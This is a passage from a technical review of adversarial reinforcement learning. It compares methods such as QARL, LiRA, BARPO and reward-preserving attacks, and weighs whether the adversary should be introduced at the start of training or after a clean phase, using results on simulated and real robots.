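Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 MuJoCo tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten seeds per method. The agent and the adversary each trained for about 500,000 steps. The comparison included plain SAC, which had no adversary, and four adversarial methods:

- RARL used a full-strength adversary throughout.
- MixedNE-LD did the same, but added noise to the updates to help them escape poor local solutions.
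- CAT, which Sheng and colleagues published in 2022, raised the adversary's force on a fixed ramp from 20% to 80% of the way through training.
- Force-Curriculum applied QARL's adaptive rule to the adversary's maximum force instead of its temperature.

The table gives each method's average change relative to plain SAC. For the first column, the researchers trained a new adversary against the finished agent. For the second, they changed properties such as mass and friction and used no adversary.

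| Method | What rises during training | Return under attack | Return with changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | nothing | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | nothing | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | force, by the clock | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force-Curriculum | force, with the agent's progress | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | skill, with the agent's progress | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The paper labels the first column simply "performance". The average of the paper's per-task returns under attack matches that column to within a few tenths of a point for the first four methods, but is about 7.6% for QARL.

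Only QARL did better under attack than plain SAC, which trained without an adversary. The other four kinds of agent did worse under attack than SAC, on average, even though they had trained against an adversary. This fits the view that a strong adversary slows learning when the number of training steps is fixed.

A few tasks with very low scores inflate the average gain of 48.7%. On Hopper Stand, QARL averaged 12 and SAC 4, a 200% improvement that accounts for more than a quarter of that average. The median gain over the 15 tasks is about 26%. The Hopper Stand scores are also odd, because all six methods did far better under attack than without an adversary. SAC, for example, scored 248 under attack and 8 without.

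The next table gives the clean return, then the return under attack, on six of the tasks.

| Task | SAC | RARL | QARL | Force-Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in Cup | 478 / 485 | 485 / 475 | 483 / 487 | 63 / 476 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 368 / 365 | 366 / 364 | 365 / 367 | 163 / 367 |
| Cartpole Swingup, sparse reward | 186 / 188 | 49 / 47 | 255 / 203 | 1 / 67 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 245 / 217 | 228 / 262 | 232 / 216 | 248 / 254 |
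| Cheetah Run | 317 / 312 | 315 / 316 | 349 / 340 | 334 / 307 |
| Hopper Hop | 42 / 42 | 34 / 40 | 57 / 46 | 21 / 14 |

The attack barely hurt plain SAC on most of these tasks, so the results are weak evidence of resistance to a dangerous adversary and better evidence of how each kind of training affected learning. In Cartpole Swingup, where the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright, RARL did as well as SAC with the ordinary reward. With a sparse reward, RARL's clean return was about a quarter of SAC's, as expected from the argument about rare rewards.

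Delaying the adversary on a fixed schedule did not prevent this failure. CAT left the adversary out for the first fifth of training and still scored only 3 on the sparse task when tested without an adversary. Perhaps the agent hadn't learned the swing by the time the adversary's strength began to increase. CAT's adversary also differed in acting through the agent's own motors, so the schedule may not explain the failure.

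A cleaner test of adaptive timing compared QARL with a version that lowered the temperature at a constant rate. With changed masses and friction, QARL scored 28 on Hopper Hop and the constant-rate version 19. On Cheetah Run, they scored 260 and 233. Both results favour the adaptive schedule, but not by much. In the main experiment, QARL scored 43 on Hopper Hop, apparently over the same range of conditions, so two sets of QARL runs differed by 15 points, more than the 9 points between the two schedules.

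Another version used the adaptive rule but drew only one temperature per iteration. It scored 13 on Hopper Hop, below the linear schedule, and 241 on Cheetah Run, slightly above it. Training against several levels of adversary skill in each iteration may therefore matter as much as adapting to the agent's progress.

### Whether to limit skill or force

QARL and Force-Curriculum used the same adaptive rule and thresholds, so comparing them comes close to testing whether an agent early in training does better against an adversary with limited skill or one with limited force. Force-Curriculum's adversary starts with little force but full skill, so it aims every push at the agent's weakest point. QARL's starts with full force but little skill and pushes hard in many directions, so the agent meets large disturbances early but seldom the worst sequence of them.

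QARL did better under attack on 13 of the 15 tasks, tied on one and lost on Pendulum Swingup, although several of its leads were tiny. In another task, a four-legged robot had to cross a windy zone to reach a goal. The QARL agent learned to anchor one leg to the ground while moving the others, and it withstood winds four times as strong as those in training. Force-Curriculum agents sometimes managed this too, while the RARL agents converged on a poor policy.

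The results without an adversary are harder to interpret. On Ball in Cup, Force-Curriculum agents scored 476 under attack but only 63 without an adversary, and they also did much worse without one on Cartpole Swingup. The policy takes the adversary's current force limit as an input, so after long practice with a high limit, the agent may have forgotten how to act when the limit is low. If so, the low scores come from how the agent used this input, not from starting with a weak force. The same problem would lower Force-Curriculum's score in the changed-physics tests, which had no adversary either.

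Reddi and colleagues point out that a force curriculum works only if the designer can change the limits on the adversary's actions during training. Limiting skill with a temperature doesn't have this requirement, so it can also weaken an adversary that has no natural force limit, as long as its policy can be made more random. But full-strength random pushes can still be harmful, and on a real robot they may cause damage.

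### LiRA and the quadruped

*LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024) measures progress by the quality of the agent's predictions. It uses model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a model of its environment and chooses actions by simulating their results. The adversary disturbs the robot to make the model's predictions fail.

LiRA, short for Light-Robust Adversary, compares two predictions. One comes from the model that the agent will use later, which doesn't know the disturbance d. The other comes from a version that receives d as an input. LiRA tries to keep the gap between them within a tolerance ρ:

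ln p(s′, r | s, a, d) − ln p(s′, r | s, a) ≤ ρ.

Here s is the state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and r is the reward. Each p is the probability density a prediction gave to the actual outcome. Kobayashi used ρ = 1.5 in simulation, which lets knowledge of the disturbance make the actual outcome at most about 4.5 (e^1.5) times as likely.

A weight λ between 0 and 1 enforces the limit on the gap. When the gap is too wide, λ rises and training pulls the adversary back toward mild random noise. When the gap is narrow, λ falls and the adversary learns to be more disruptive. The adversary therefore grows stronger only when the model can keep up, rather than on a fixed schedule.

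In simulation, Kobayashi used a worm-like robot whose tail joints the adversary could move. On average, λ was 0.47 with two tail joints, 0.63 with three and 0.69 with four. The same tolerance thus produced a weaker adversary where the adversary could do more damage. A single preset ramp would not make this adjustment.

The changes in λ during training also resembled a curriculum. λ dropped at the beginning, because the untrained adversary did little harm and the model couldn't yet account for disturbances. It then rose and stayed high until about the middle of training, which kept the adversary weak. Later it fell again.

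Kobayashi compared LiRA with training under mild noise and under an unrestricted adversary, using 12 trained models for each condition. A combined score counted losses in both calm and disturbed tests, so values nearer zero are better. With two tail joints, LiRA scored −689, the unrestricted adversary −994 and mild noise −1,044. With four, the scores were −360, −394 and −556, in the same order. LiRA scored best both times, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The test disturbances were noise generated in advance, so the scores don't show how LiRA would perform against an adversary trained to defeat it. Kobayashi also didn't compare LiRA with a fixed ramp.

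A real four-legged robot trained with this method learned how far to step and how stiffly to resist horizontal forces. It started with existing routines for walking and for yielding to forces. The adversary applied virtual forces through the robot's control system, so nobody had to push the robot during training.

Training took 160 episodes of up to 30 seconds each, or about 80 minutes by the robot's internal clock. Because of delays, collecting the data took just under two hours. The whole experiment took more than six hours, including updating the model, resetting the robot and cooling its motors.

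The disturbances stayed close to mild noise for the first half of training, then grew in the second half, with repeated rises and falls. In this experiment λ depended on the robot's state, and Kobayashi suggests that the adversary weakened quickly whenever the robot entered unfamiliar states. Limits of this kind can also restrain an adversary that acts from the first step.

After 40 minutes of training, the robot tried to stand in place even under a virtual force close to its own weight, and lost its balance. After 80 minutes, it walked in the direction of the force, and its return had risen from 682 to 703. It also kept its balance when a person pulled it in four directions. The later policy had twice as much training and faced stronger disturbances, so the improvement can't be credited to the adversary alone. Kobayashi did not compare this method with an unrestricted adversary, judging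 that too risky after an excessive disturbance during debugging toppled the robot and damaged its frame.

### Opponents that follow the win rate

When the adversary is an opposing player, the agent's win rate is the natural measure of its progress. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses win rates to set the opponent's level in a benchmark based on StarCraft II. A team of learning agents, each controlling one unit, fights units controlled by the game's built-in program. The program has ten difficulty levels, and most research trains and tests only at level 7.

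The method starts at level 5. At each evaluation, the agents play 32 games, and the rule considers the last 20 evaluations. It moves the opponent up one level if three conditions hold together:

- the average win rate is above a threshold;
- win rates and rewards are steady;
- a smoothed measure of recent improvement is clearly positive.

Jin and colleagues' method moves the opponent down a level if the win rate is too low or rewards are falling ever faster, provided that the smoothed measure is also clearly negative. It requires strong evidence before moving the opponent up, because a premature promotion can wipe out what the agents have learned, while an unnecessary demotion wastes only a few evaluations.

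In five runs per method, the new method beat QMIX, the standard algorithm it builds on, on several difficult maps. After 2 million steps, QMIX won about 45%, 10% and 15% of games on three of them, while the new method won about 65%, 50% and 50%. On another map, where the enemy had an extra unit, the new method won 40% of games after 5 million steps, compared with about 10% for QMIX. It was no better than QMIX on a map with three types of unit that need different tactics.

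An easy start also delayed the first wins at the test level. On three maps, the standard algorithms began winning at that level after about 200,000 steps, while the adaptive method needed more than 500,000. Jin and colleagues attribute the delay to the difference between the early training levels and the test level, and argue that the better final results make up for it.

These gains can't be credited to the schedule alone, because the method also includes a new way of calculating each unit's contribution to the result. Without this calculation, the final win rate on one map fell from 80% to 68%, and on another map the agents deteriorated after about 600,000 steps as the difficulty changed. The study didn't train agents with the new calculation against a fixed opponent, so it doesn't show how much the schedule adds.

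The built-in scripted opponent also differs from a learned worst-case adversary because it follows fixed rules at each level and doesn't search for the team's weaknesses. At levels 8 to 10, it gains unfair advantages such as a view of the whole map or extra resources. Agents that beat it may still fail against an opponent trained to exploit them.

### The genetic curriculum

Song and Schneider's genetic curriculum (2022) adapts the training scenarios instead of an opponent's strength. It finds scenarios that the agent currently fails, such as particular obstacle courses, and recombines and alters them to make new ones for training. As the agent improves, scenarios it has learned to handle drop out and the search finds others that it fails, so nobody has to decide in advance when training should become harder.

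This rival method did best in Song's comparison with RARL and other adversarial methods. Selecting failures alone doesn't explain its success, because an agent that Song trained only on random courses it currently failed did worse than one trained on ordinary random courses. The method probably works better because its recombined scenarios resemble one another, so what the agent learns on one course helps it with the next.

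The scenarios are open-loop, which means they don't respond to what the agent does once an episode begins. An obstacle course can be hard, for example, but it can't include a push that is triggered when the walker loses its balance. Song's tests didn't include a reactive adversary either.

### Problems with measuring progress

With an adaptive schedule, researchers don't have to choose a starting step, but they do have to choose a measure of progress and a threshold. Poor choices can cancel the benefit. In tests with changed physics on Cheetah Run, QARL scored between 265 and 267 with thresholds of 20 and 30. It scored 234 with a threshold of 5 and 233 with a threshold of 100, the same as the linear schedule. Reddi and colleagues found that the temperature dropped too fast with the low threshold, while the agent could not reach the return required by the high one.

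The limit on each temperature change mattered even more on the sparse Cartpole task, where the score was 184 with a limit of 0.5 and zero with a limit of 0.7. Reddi and colleagues reply that some initial tuning found one limit that worked in every environment. The return threshold still varied by task, from 1 to 2,000. For Cheetah Run, it was 10 in the paper's first version and 40 in the conference version, although the summary results were identical.

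Kobayashi also chose LiRA's tolerance by hand and describes the search as burdensome. The argument for using a tolerance is that it is easier to choose than a maximum disturbance, because simple tests give its upper and lower bounds and the value chosen for one version of the worm task worked on the others.

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead, because a high return under attack may mean that the agent is strong or that the adversary is attacking poorly. At the start of LiRA's training, for example, the prediction gap was small because neither the adversary nor the model had learned much, so the rule lowered λ, allowing more disturbance. This did little harm while the adversary was untrained, but the same mistake later in training could be more serious.

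**Stalled schedules.** If the agent never reaches the threshold, it never faces the full adversary. This happened to QARL when the threshold was too high. As published, the StarCraft rule promotes agents only while their results are still improving, so a team that wins every game at one level could also stay there indefinitely. Ayabe and colleagues' probability likewise stops rising when the agent's score levels off, whether the agent is struggling or has mastered the current attacks. A low threshold such as QARL's makes stalling less likely but protects the agent less. Designers can at least detect a stall by recording the adversary's final strength and testing the finished agent against the full adversary, as Reddi and colleagues did.

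If noise moves the measure back and forth across the threshold, the adversary's strength will move with it. At a true win rate of 50%, the win rate measured over a set of 32 games has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Averaging 20 sets cuts this to about 2 points but slows the response to a real collapse. Jin and colleagues tested this trade-off and found that windows of 10 and 30 evaluations both did worse than 20. Performance fell most when they moved the promotion and demotion limits closer together, which made the level change too often. They report that results held up within their recommended ranges, but they acknowledge that the rule has many settings and plan to automate the tuning.

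Measuring progress accurately also takes experience. QARL's settings include ten test episodes per iteration, as many as the agent and adversary together use for training. A fixed ramp doesn't need these episodes to set the adversary's strength, so a fair comparison of speed should count them.

A slow response can be as harmful as an unstable one. Kobayashi extended the quadruped's training from 160 to 240 episodes to see whether the balance would last. The disturbances became more aggressive and the robot failed more often, but λ rose too slowly to weaken the adversary before the experiment ended. Kobayashi suspects that the worst failures made up too little of the stored data to influence the updates, and suggests replaying them more often.

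## Keeping the adversary from the first step

There are two objections to delaying the adversary. One is that early exposure teaches the agent things that late exposure can't. The other is that the harm comes from an adversary that is too strong or has the wrong objective, so a later start only postpones the problem.

### Why early exposure might help

An agent that trains in calm conditions can learn habits that work only there. A simulated walker might learn to move fast by leaning so far forward that a light push topples it. If the adversary is present from the start, that gait never earns a high reward, so the agent has nothing to unlearn later. An early adversary also changes where the agent goes. In the valley with two bridges, fog from the first day would give the agent plenty of practice on the wide bridge.

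A learned adversary may not need a schedule at all, because its first attacks are clumsy and they improve as the agent improves.

Pinto and colleagues trained the agent and the adversary from the first iteration on tasks that included HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d. They reported that their method was more stable than ordinary training, and that their agents did better even in tests without an adversary. Those results would be hard to explain if an early adversary always did serious damage. But they didn't train any agents that met the adversary late, so their results support using an adversary but don't show that introducing it early is better than introducing it late.

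Other researchers have had much less success with RARL. Song's RARL agents failed up to 91% of test runs, and in Reddi and colleagues' comparison, RARL did slightly worse under attack than plain SAC. These studies used different tasks and settings from the original, so they don't refute its results, but they suggest that an adversary that starts out unskilled can't be relied on to improve as fast as the agent.

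Nakanishi and colleagues offer an explanation. They suggest that alternating training struggles to reach its equilibrium in practice, because the two sides have to learn at well-matched speeds. Their own results on Walker2d fit this account:

| Method | Adversary | Environment steps | Clean return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | none | 1.5M | 5,866 | 337 |
| SAC-PPO | learns by trial and error in the simulator | 6.5M | 3,493 | 1,343 |
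| VALT-SOFT | learns from the agent's own value estimates | 1.5M | 5,604 | 4,981 |

SAC-PPO and VALT-SOFT train the agent with the same algorithm and perturbation budget, and neither has a clean phase. SAC-PPO's clean return was 40% below plain SAC's, while VALT-SOFT's was 4% below, and VALT-SOFT was far more robust. The scores come from one median policy per method, but a gap this large suggests that the kind of adversary can matter a lot when the timing is the same.

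The best evidence that exposure is worth the loss in clean return is the HalfCheetah experiment described earlier, in which Nakanishi and colleagues gathered none, half or all of the agent's data under attack. Training on attacked data made the agent more robust but lowered its clean return, and the tradeoff got worse as the share rose. Going from none to half lowered clean return by 1,301 points and raised return under attack by 1,370. Going from half to all lowered clean return by another 1,682 points and raised return under attack by only 669.

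This experiment tests whether the adversary should shape the agent's data at all, but not when it should start, because the share of data gathered under attack stayed fixed throughout each run. An agent that gathered data without the adversary for the first half of training and with it for the second might have done better or worse than the one that mixed the two throughout.

### The wind-farm controllers

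*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* comes closer to a comparison of timing. Its simulated farm has two turbines, one behind the other. The controller can turn them slightly out of the wind so that the slow air behind the front turbine misses the rear one. The controller's reward is the farm's power relative to that of a farm without this steering. The adversary falsifies the sensor readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power.

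The study trained the two sides in three ways, and the adversary enters differently in each:

- In Self-Play, the controller and the adversary learn at the same time, from the first step.
- In the Arms Race, they take turns in rounds of 250,000 steps. An adversary trains against the latest controller, and the next controller then trains against that adversary alone.
- In Synthetic Self-Play, the two sides also take turns, but each controller faces a random opponent in every episode, drawn from all the earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise.

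Self-Play is therefore the only one of the three in which the controller trains against an adversary that is still early in its own training. Training settled into a state where the adversary dominated the controller. Self-Play's adversaries also did the most damage to an expert controller that plans with a simulation of the wakes.

In the Arms Race too, most adversaries beat the controller from the same round, and few controllers earned a positive reward against a wide range of opponents. But the Arms Race also produced the best single controller, the seventh. In its worst case, that controller produced 8% more power than a farm that doesn't steer, while the other controllers in the final comparison produced 32% and 39% less than that baseline in theirs.

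This counts against the idea that two beginners will naturally keep pace with each other. It is weaker evidence for a late start, because the Arms Race changes the opponent as well as the timing. Each of its controllers trains against one fixed, finished adversary, so its task doesn't change during a round. Self-Play also gathered data from one simulation at a time, while the other two methods ran six in parallel. The researchers picked the seventh controller because it did best on average against the adversaries, but its neighbours in the series did much worse.

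The controllers can't be ranked simply by clean performance either. Synthetic Self-Play performed best in calm conditions for almost the whole series, but lost its ability to operate without an adversary after the eighth round, while Self-Play kept its performance.

The strength of the adversary may matter more here than any of these differences. The true wind direction varied only from 267 to 273 degrees, but the adversary could shift the reading by up to 10 degrees either way, so it could make the reading 270 degrees whatever the true direction. The same goes for wind speed, which varied between 6 and 7 metres per second while the adversary could add or subtract up to 4. A controller can learn not to depend on such readings, but changing when the adversary is introduced will not make them informative.

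### How a strong adversary creates traps

Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, argue that the strongest adversary harms learning by adding many local optima with low returns to the objective. They consider false observations that never change which action is best. Under that assumption, the best policy without an adversary is also the best policy with one, so an agent need not choose between reward and robustness. In practice, however, training can stop at one of the low-return local optima.

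Their example has two states and two actions, A and B. The adversary can make either state look like the other. The table gives the approximate value of each simple policy, averaged over the two starting states.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value, no adversary | Value, worst false observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| B | A | 0.2 | −2.1 |
| A | B | −2.1 | −2.1 |
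| A | A | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The adversary can't hurt an agent that always plays B, because the agent does the same thing whatever it sees. Without an adversary, the agent can improve by switching to A in state 2, and then by switching to A in state 1, which gives it the best policy.

With the adversary present, the first switch lowers the value from −0.7 to −2.1, because the adversary swaps the two states as soon as the agent treats them differently. The agent could avoid the swap by shifting gradually toward A in both states at once, but that also lowers its return at first. So it keeps its current policy, which is robust but mediocre. Li and colleagues report that about a third of starting policies led to a poor policy of this kind.

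The example supports a clean phase, although the paper doesn't use it that way. An agent that trained without the adversary would reach the policy that always plays A. The adversary could then start at full strength and do no damage. The delay has to be long enough, though, because the agent would be at its most vulnerable if the adversary started after the first switch.

### ARPO and BARPO

Li and colleagues use the name ARPO (adversarially robust policy optimisation) for training against the strongest adversary. Their version builds on PPO. The agent gathers data without interference, and at each update the algorithm searches for the false observation within the budget that would most hurt the update's objective. It then trains the policy to do well given that observation.

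Their alternative, BARPO, searches for the false observation that most changes the agent's choice of action, measured by KL divergence, whether or not the change lowers the return. Such an attack usually does damage, but it isn't the worst possible one, so the low-return regions of the objective become shallower. A weaker adversary might reduce a barrier like the drop from −0.7 to −2.1 in the two-state example.

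They also tested both methods with the ordinary PPO objective added, so every update trains the policy on both true and false observations. The table gives clean return, then the worst return over six attacks.

| Task | PPO, no adversary | ARPO | ARPO plus ordinary objective | BARPO | BARPO plus ordinary objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
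| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

ARPO's results look like those of the agent that always plays B. On Ant, it kept 96% of its clean return under the worst attack, but that clean return was less than a third of PPO's. On Humanoid, a much harder task with 348 readings, ARPO reached a clean return of 551, compared with 5,227 for PPO and 6,177 for BARPO.

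BARPO had a higher clean return than ARPO on every task. Its worst return was also 1.6 to 3.1 times as high on every task except Hopper, where the two were nearly equal. BARPO achieved this by making the adversary less harmful during training, without delaying its start.

Adding the ordinary objective to ARPO raised the clean return from 1,709 to 5,390 on Ant and from 551 to 6,035 on Humanoid. The agent evidently needed some undisturbed training, but it didn't need to have all of it before facing the adversary. The effect on robustness was mixed. ARPO's worst return nearly doubled on Walker2d, hardly changed on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and fell by 28% on Ant.

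The weight given to the adversarial part also matters a great deal. Cutting it to a tenth of its usual value in BARPO raised the clean return on Ant from 5,024 to 5,596 but lowered the worst return from 2,825 to 439. On Hopper, the same cut lowered both returns.

SA-PPO, an earlier method, and BARPO were trained for the same number of steps and with the same schedule for raising the budget. Both search for the same false observations, but SA-PPO uses them only for a smoothness penalty, while BARPO trains the policy to earn reward in spite of them. With the ordinary objective, BARPO's worst return was 2,699 on Walker2d, compared with 997 for SA-PPO, and 3,181 on HalfCheetah, compared with 1,443. The gains on Hopper and Ant were much smaller, at 4% and 20%.

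Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported results for a median one, so the table doesn't show how often each method failed. The scores under attack also vary widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 1,600 for BARPO's worst return on HalfCheetah.

The evidence for traps is also stronger in the two-state example than in the simulated robots, where a low return at the end of a fixed run might mean that the agent is stuck or just that it is learning slowly. The ARPO results do show that an agent can end up with a poor policy even when the adversary never interferes with its data collection. Corrupted early data, which Nakanishi and colleagues suggested as the explanation for their failed runs on Ant, therefore can't be the only cause of such failures.

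### Reward-preserving attacks

BARPO weakens the adversary everywhere, whereas *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) weakens it only where the agent couldn't otherwise recover.

Their example is a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary can hide almost everything from the agent without much effect, because one step to the left or right makes little difference. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. That may be fine if there is another route, since the agent should learn to take it, but if the bridge is the only way to the goal, the agent has practically no way to complete the task.

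No schedule based on training time can solve this problem, because at any training step the same budget ε applies to both the open ground and the bridge. The agent learns little on the open ground if ε is low enough to let it cross the bridge, and it can't cross if ε is high enough to be useful on the open ground.

Schott and colleagues therefore limit the attack by the reward that it leaves within reach. Let Q_clean(s, a) be the best return achievable from state s after action a with no adversary, and Q_worst(s, a) the best achievable against the strongest adversary allowed. An attack is α-reward-preserving if the best policy against it can still achieve at least

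Q_worst(s, a) + α × [Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

If the clean value is 100 and the worst-case value is 20, an attack with α = 0.6 must leave an achievable return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The adversary has no extra limit at α = 0 and can't reduce the achievable return at α = 1.

The limit still leaves the agent a reason to prefer safe routes. Suppose a short bridge is worth 100 in calm conditions and 20 in the worst case, while a long one is worth 90 and 60. If the adversary uses its full allowance at α = 0.6, the short bridge is worth 68 and the long one 78, so the agent should take the long one. At α = 0.9, the values are 92 and 87, so it should take the short one. In general, the agent should take the safer route when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in calm conditions, provided the adversary gets close to its limit on both routes.

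In a small grid world, Schott and colleagues compared this with the standard worst-case solution. The standard agent became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal and still took the uncertainty into account.

Designers still have to choose the largest attack to allow. If that attack can destroy all reward everywhere, every route has the same worst-case value. The adversary then gives the agent no reason to prefer the safer route, and the best policy is the same as without an adversary.

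### From the definition to a training method

Nobody can compute these best policies for a complex robot. Schott and colleagues substitute a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind it, and train networks to predict that copy's return after an attack of a given size. Training against the adversary then works like this:

1. An existing gradient-based attack supplies the direction of the false observation.
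2. The program tries 40 sizes for the attack and finds the largest one that should preserve the required share of the return. Call it η*.
3. It draws the actual size at random from an exponential distribution, with a 1% chance of exceeding η*.
4. The agent and the prediction networks learn from the result.

Step 3 makes the adversary much weaker than the definition allows. Each draw has a 1% chance of exceeding η*, so the average draw is η* divided by −ln(0.01), or about 22% of η*. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this is cautious and note that a lower α can compensate. They also allow rare draws as large as 0.5, although they calculated η* with a limit of 0.3.

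The experiments used HalfCheetah, with three training seeds per setting. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 did well across the range of attack sizes, and α = 0.6 was best. Agents trained against one fixed attack size were robust mainly to that size. Agents trained against sizes drawn evenly from a range were more broadly robust, but in the main test they scored below the α = 0.6 agent at every attack size and with no attack.

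The lead was less consistent against two other kinds of attack. Agents trained for a particular attack size sometimes did slightly better at that size but worse in calm conditions or under stronger attacks. The tests used the same families of attack as the training, and none included a separate adversary trained against the finished agent, which might do more damage.

This comparison supports matching the attack to the state. It can't show how much of the benefit comes from weakening the attack in critical states, because the method also produces a particular mix of many small attacks and a few large ones. A useful control would draw attack sizes from the same mix regardless of the state.

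### Whether a limit on strength can replace a delay

A clean phase is a simple limit on the adversary's strength, which it holds at zero in every state for a fixed time before lifting the limit everywhere at once. If BARPO or reward-preserving attacks can keep the task learnable throughout training, a clean phase looks like a crude substitute for choosing the right adversary.

But neither method starts with an untrained agent and an adversary at its final strength. The next table compares their starting points with those of three other methods.

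| Method | Agent at the start | Adversary at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues' method | untrained | full budget, untrained |
| Quantal Adversarial RL | untrained | full force, limited skill |
| VALT-SOFT with falling temperature, on Ant | untrained | full budget, nearly random choices |
| BARPO | untrained | budget of zero, then a ramp |
| Reward-preserving attacks | trained for 20 million clean steps | size depends on the state |

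BARPO raises the adversary's budget from zero over the first 75% of training, so on Ant the budget reaches its final value only after 7.5 million of the 10 million steps. Li and colleagues took this schedule from earlier work and didn't test BARPO without it. Their ARPO algorithm also takes a budget schedule as an input. If ARPO used the same ramp, which the paper implies but doesn't state, then changing the adversary's objective gave protection that a gradual start alone did not.

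The reward-preserving agents trained for 20 million steps without an adversary, then for 30 million with one, so the clean phase made up 40% of their training. The agents trained against fixed and random sizes started from the same pretrained agent. The experiment therefore shows that the adversary's strength still matters after a clean phase, but it can't show whether a well-chosen strength makes the clean phase unnecessary.

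This method seems to need its clean phase. The program measures an attack by how much return it takes from the lagging copy of the agent. An untrained runner earns almost nothing with or without an attack, so there is no gap to preserve, and even the largest attack would pass the test. The limit protects the agent only once it has some reward to lose. The original definition avoids this flaw because it refers to the best possible policy, but an attack that leaves 60% of the gap within reach of a perfect agent may still leave nothing within reach of a beginner.

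An experiment could separate the two explanations by training four groups of agents. Two would face a restrained adversary and two an unrestrained one, and only one group in each pair would start with a clean phase. If the clean phase helped only against the unrestrained adversary, its only effect would be to limit the adversary's strength. Neither Li and colleagues nor Schott and colleagues ran this comparison.

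Which side is right probably also depends on the task. When false observations never change the best action, as Li and colleagues assume, the ideal clean policy is also the ideal robust one, so a clean phase moves the agent toward the right policy. The agent may still not reach it. Their PPO agents trained without an adversary earned high clean returns on all four robots but collapsed under attack. The assumption fails in the valley with two bridges, because fog changes which bridge is best. It can also fail when the adversary pushes the system directly, as in the linear-quadratic games, where the best controller without an adversary may be unsafe with one. In those tasks, a clean phase trains the agent toward a policy it will later have to abandon, so a weak adversary from the first step has a clearer advantage.
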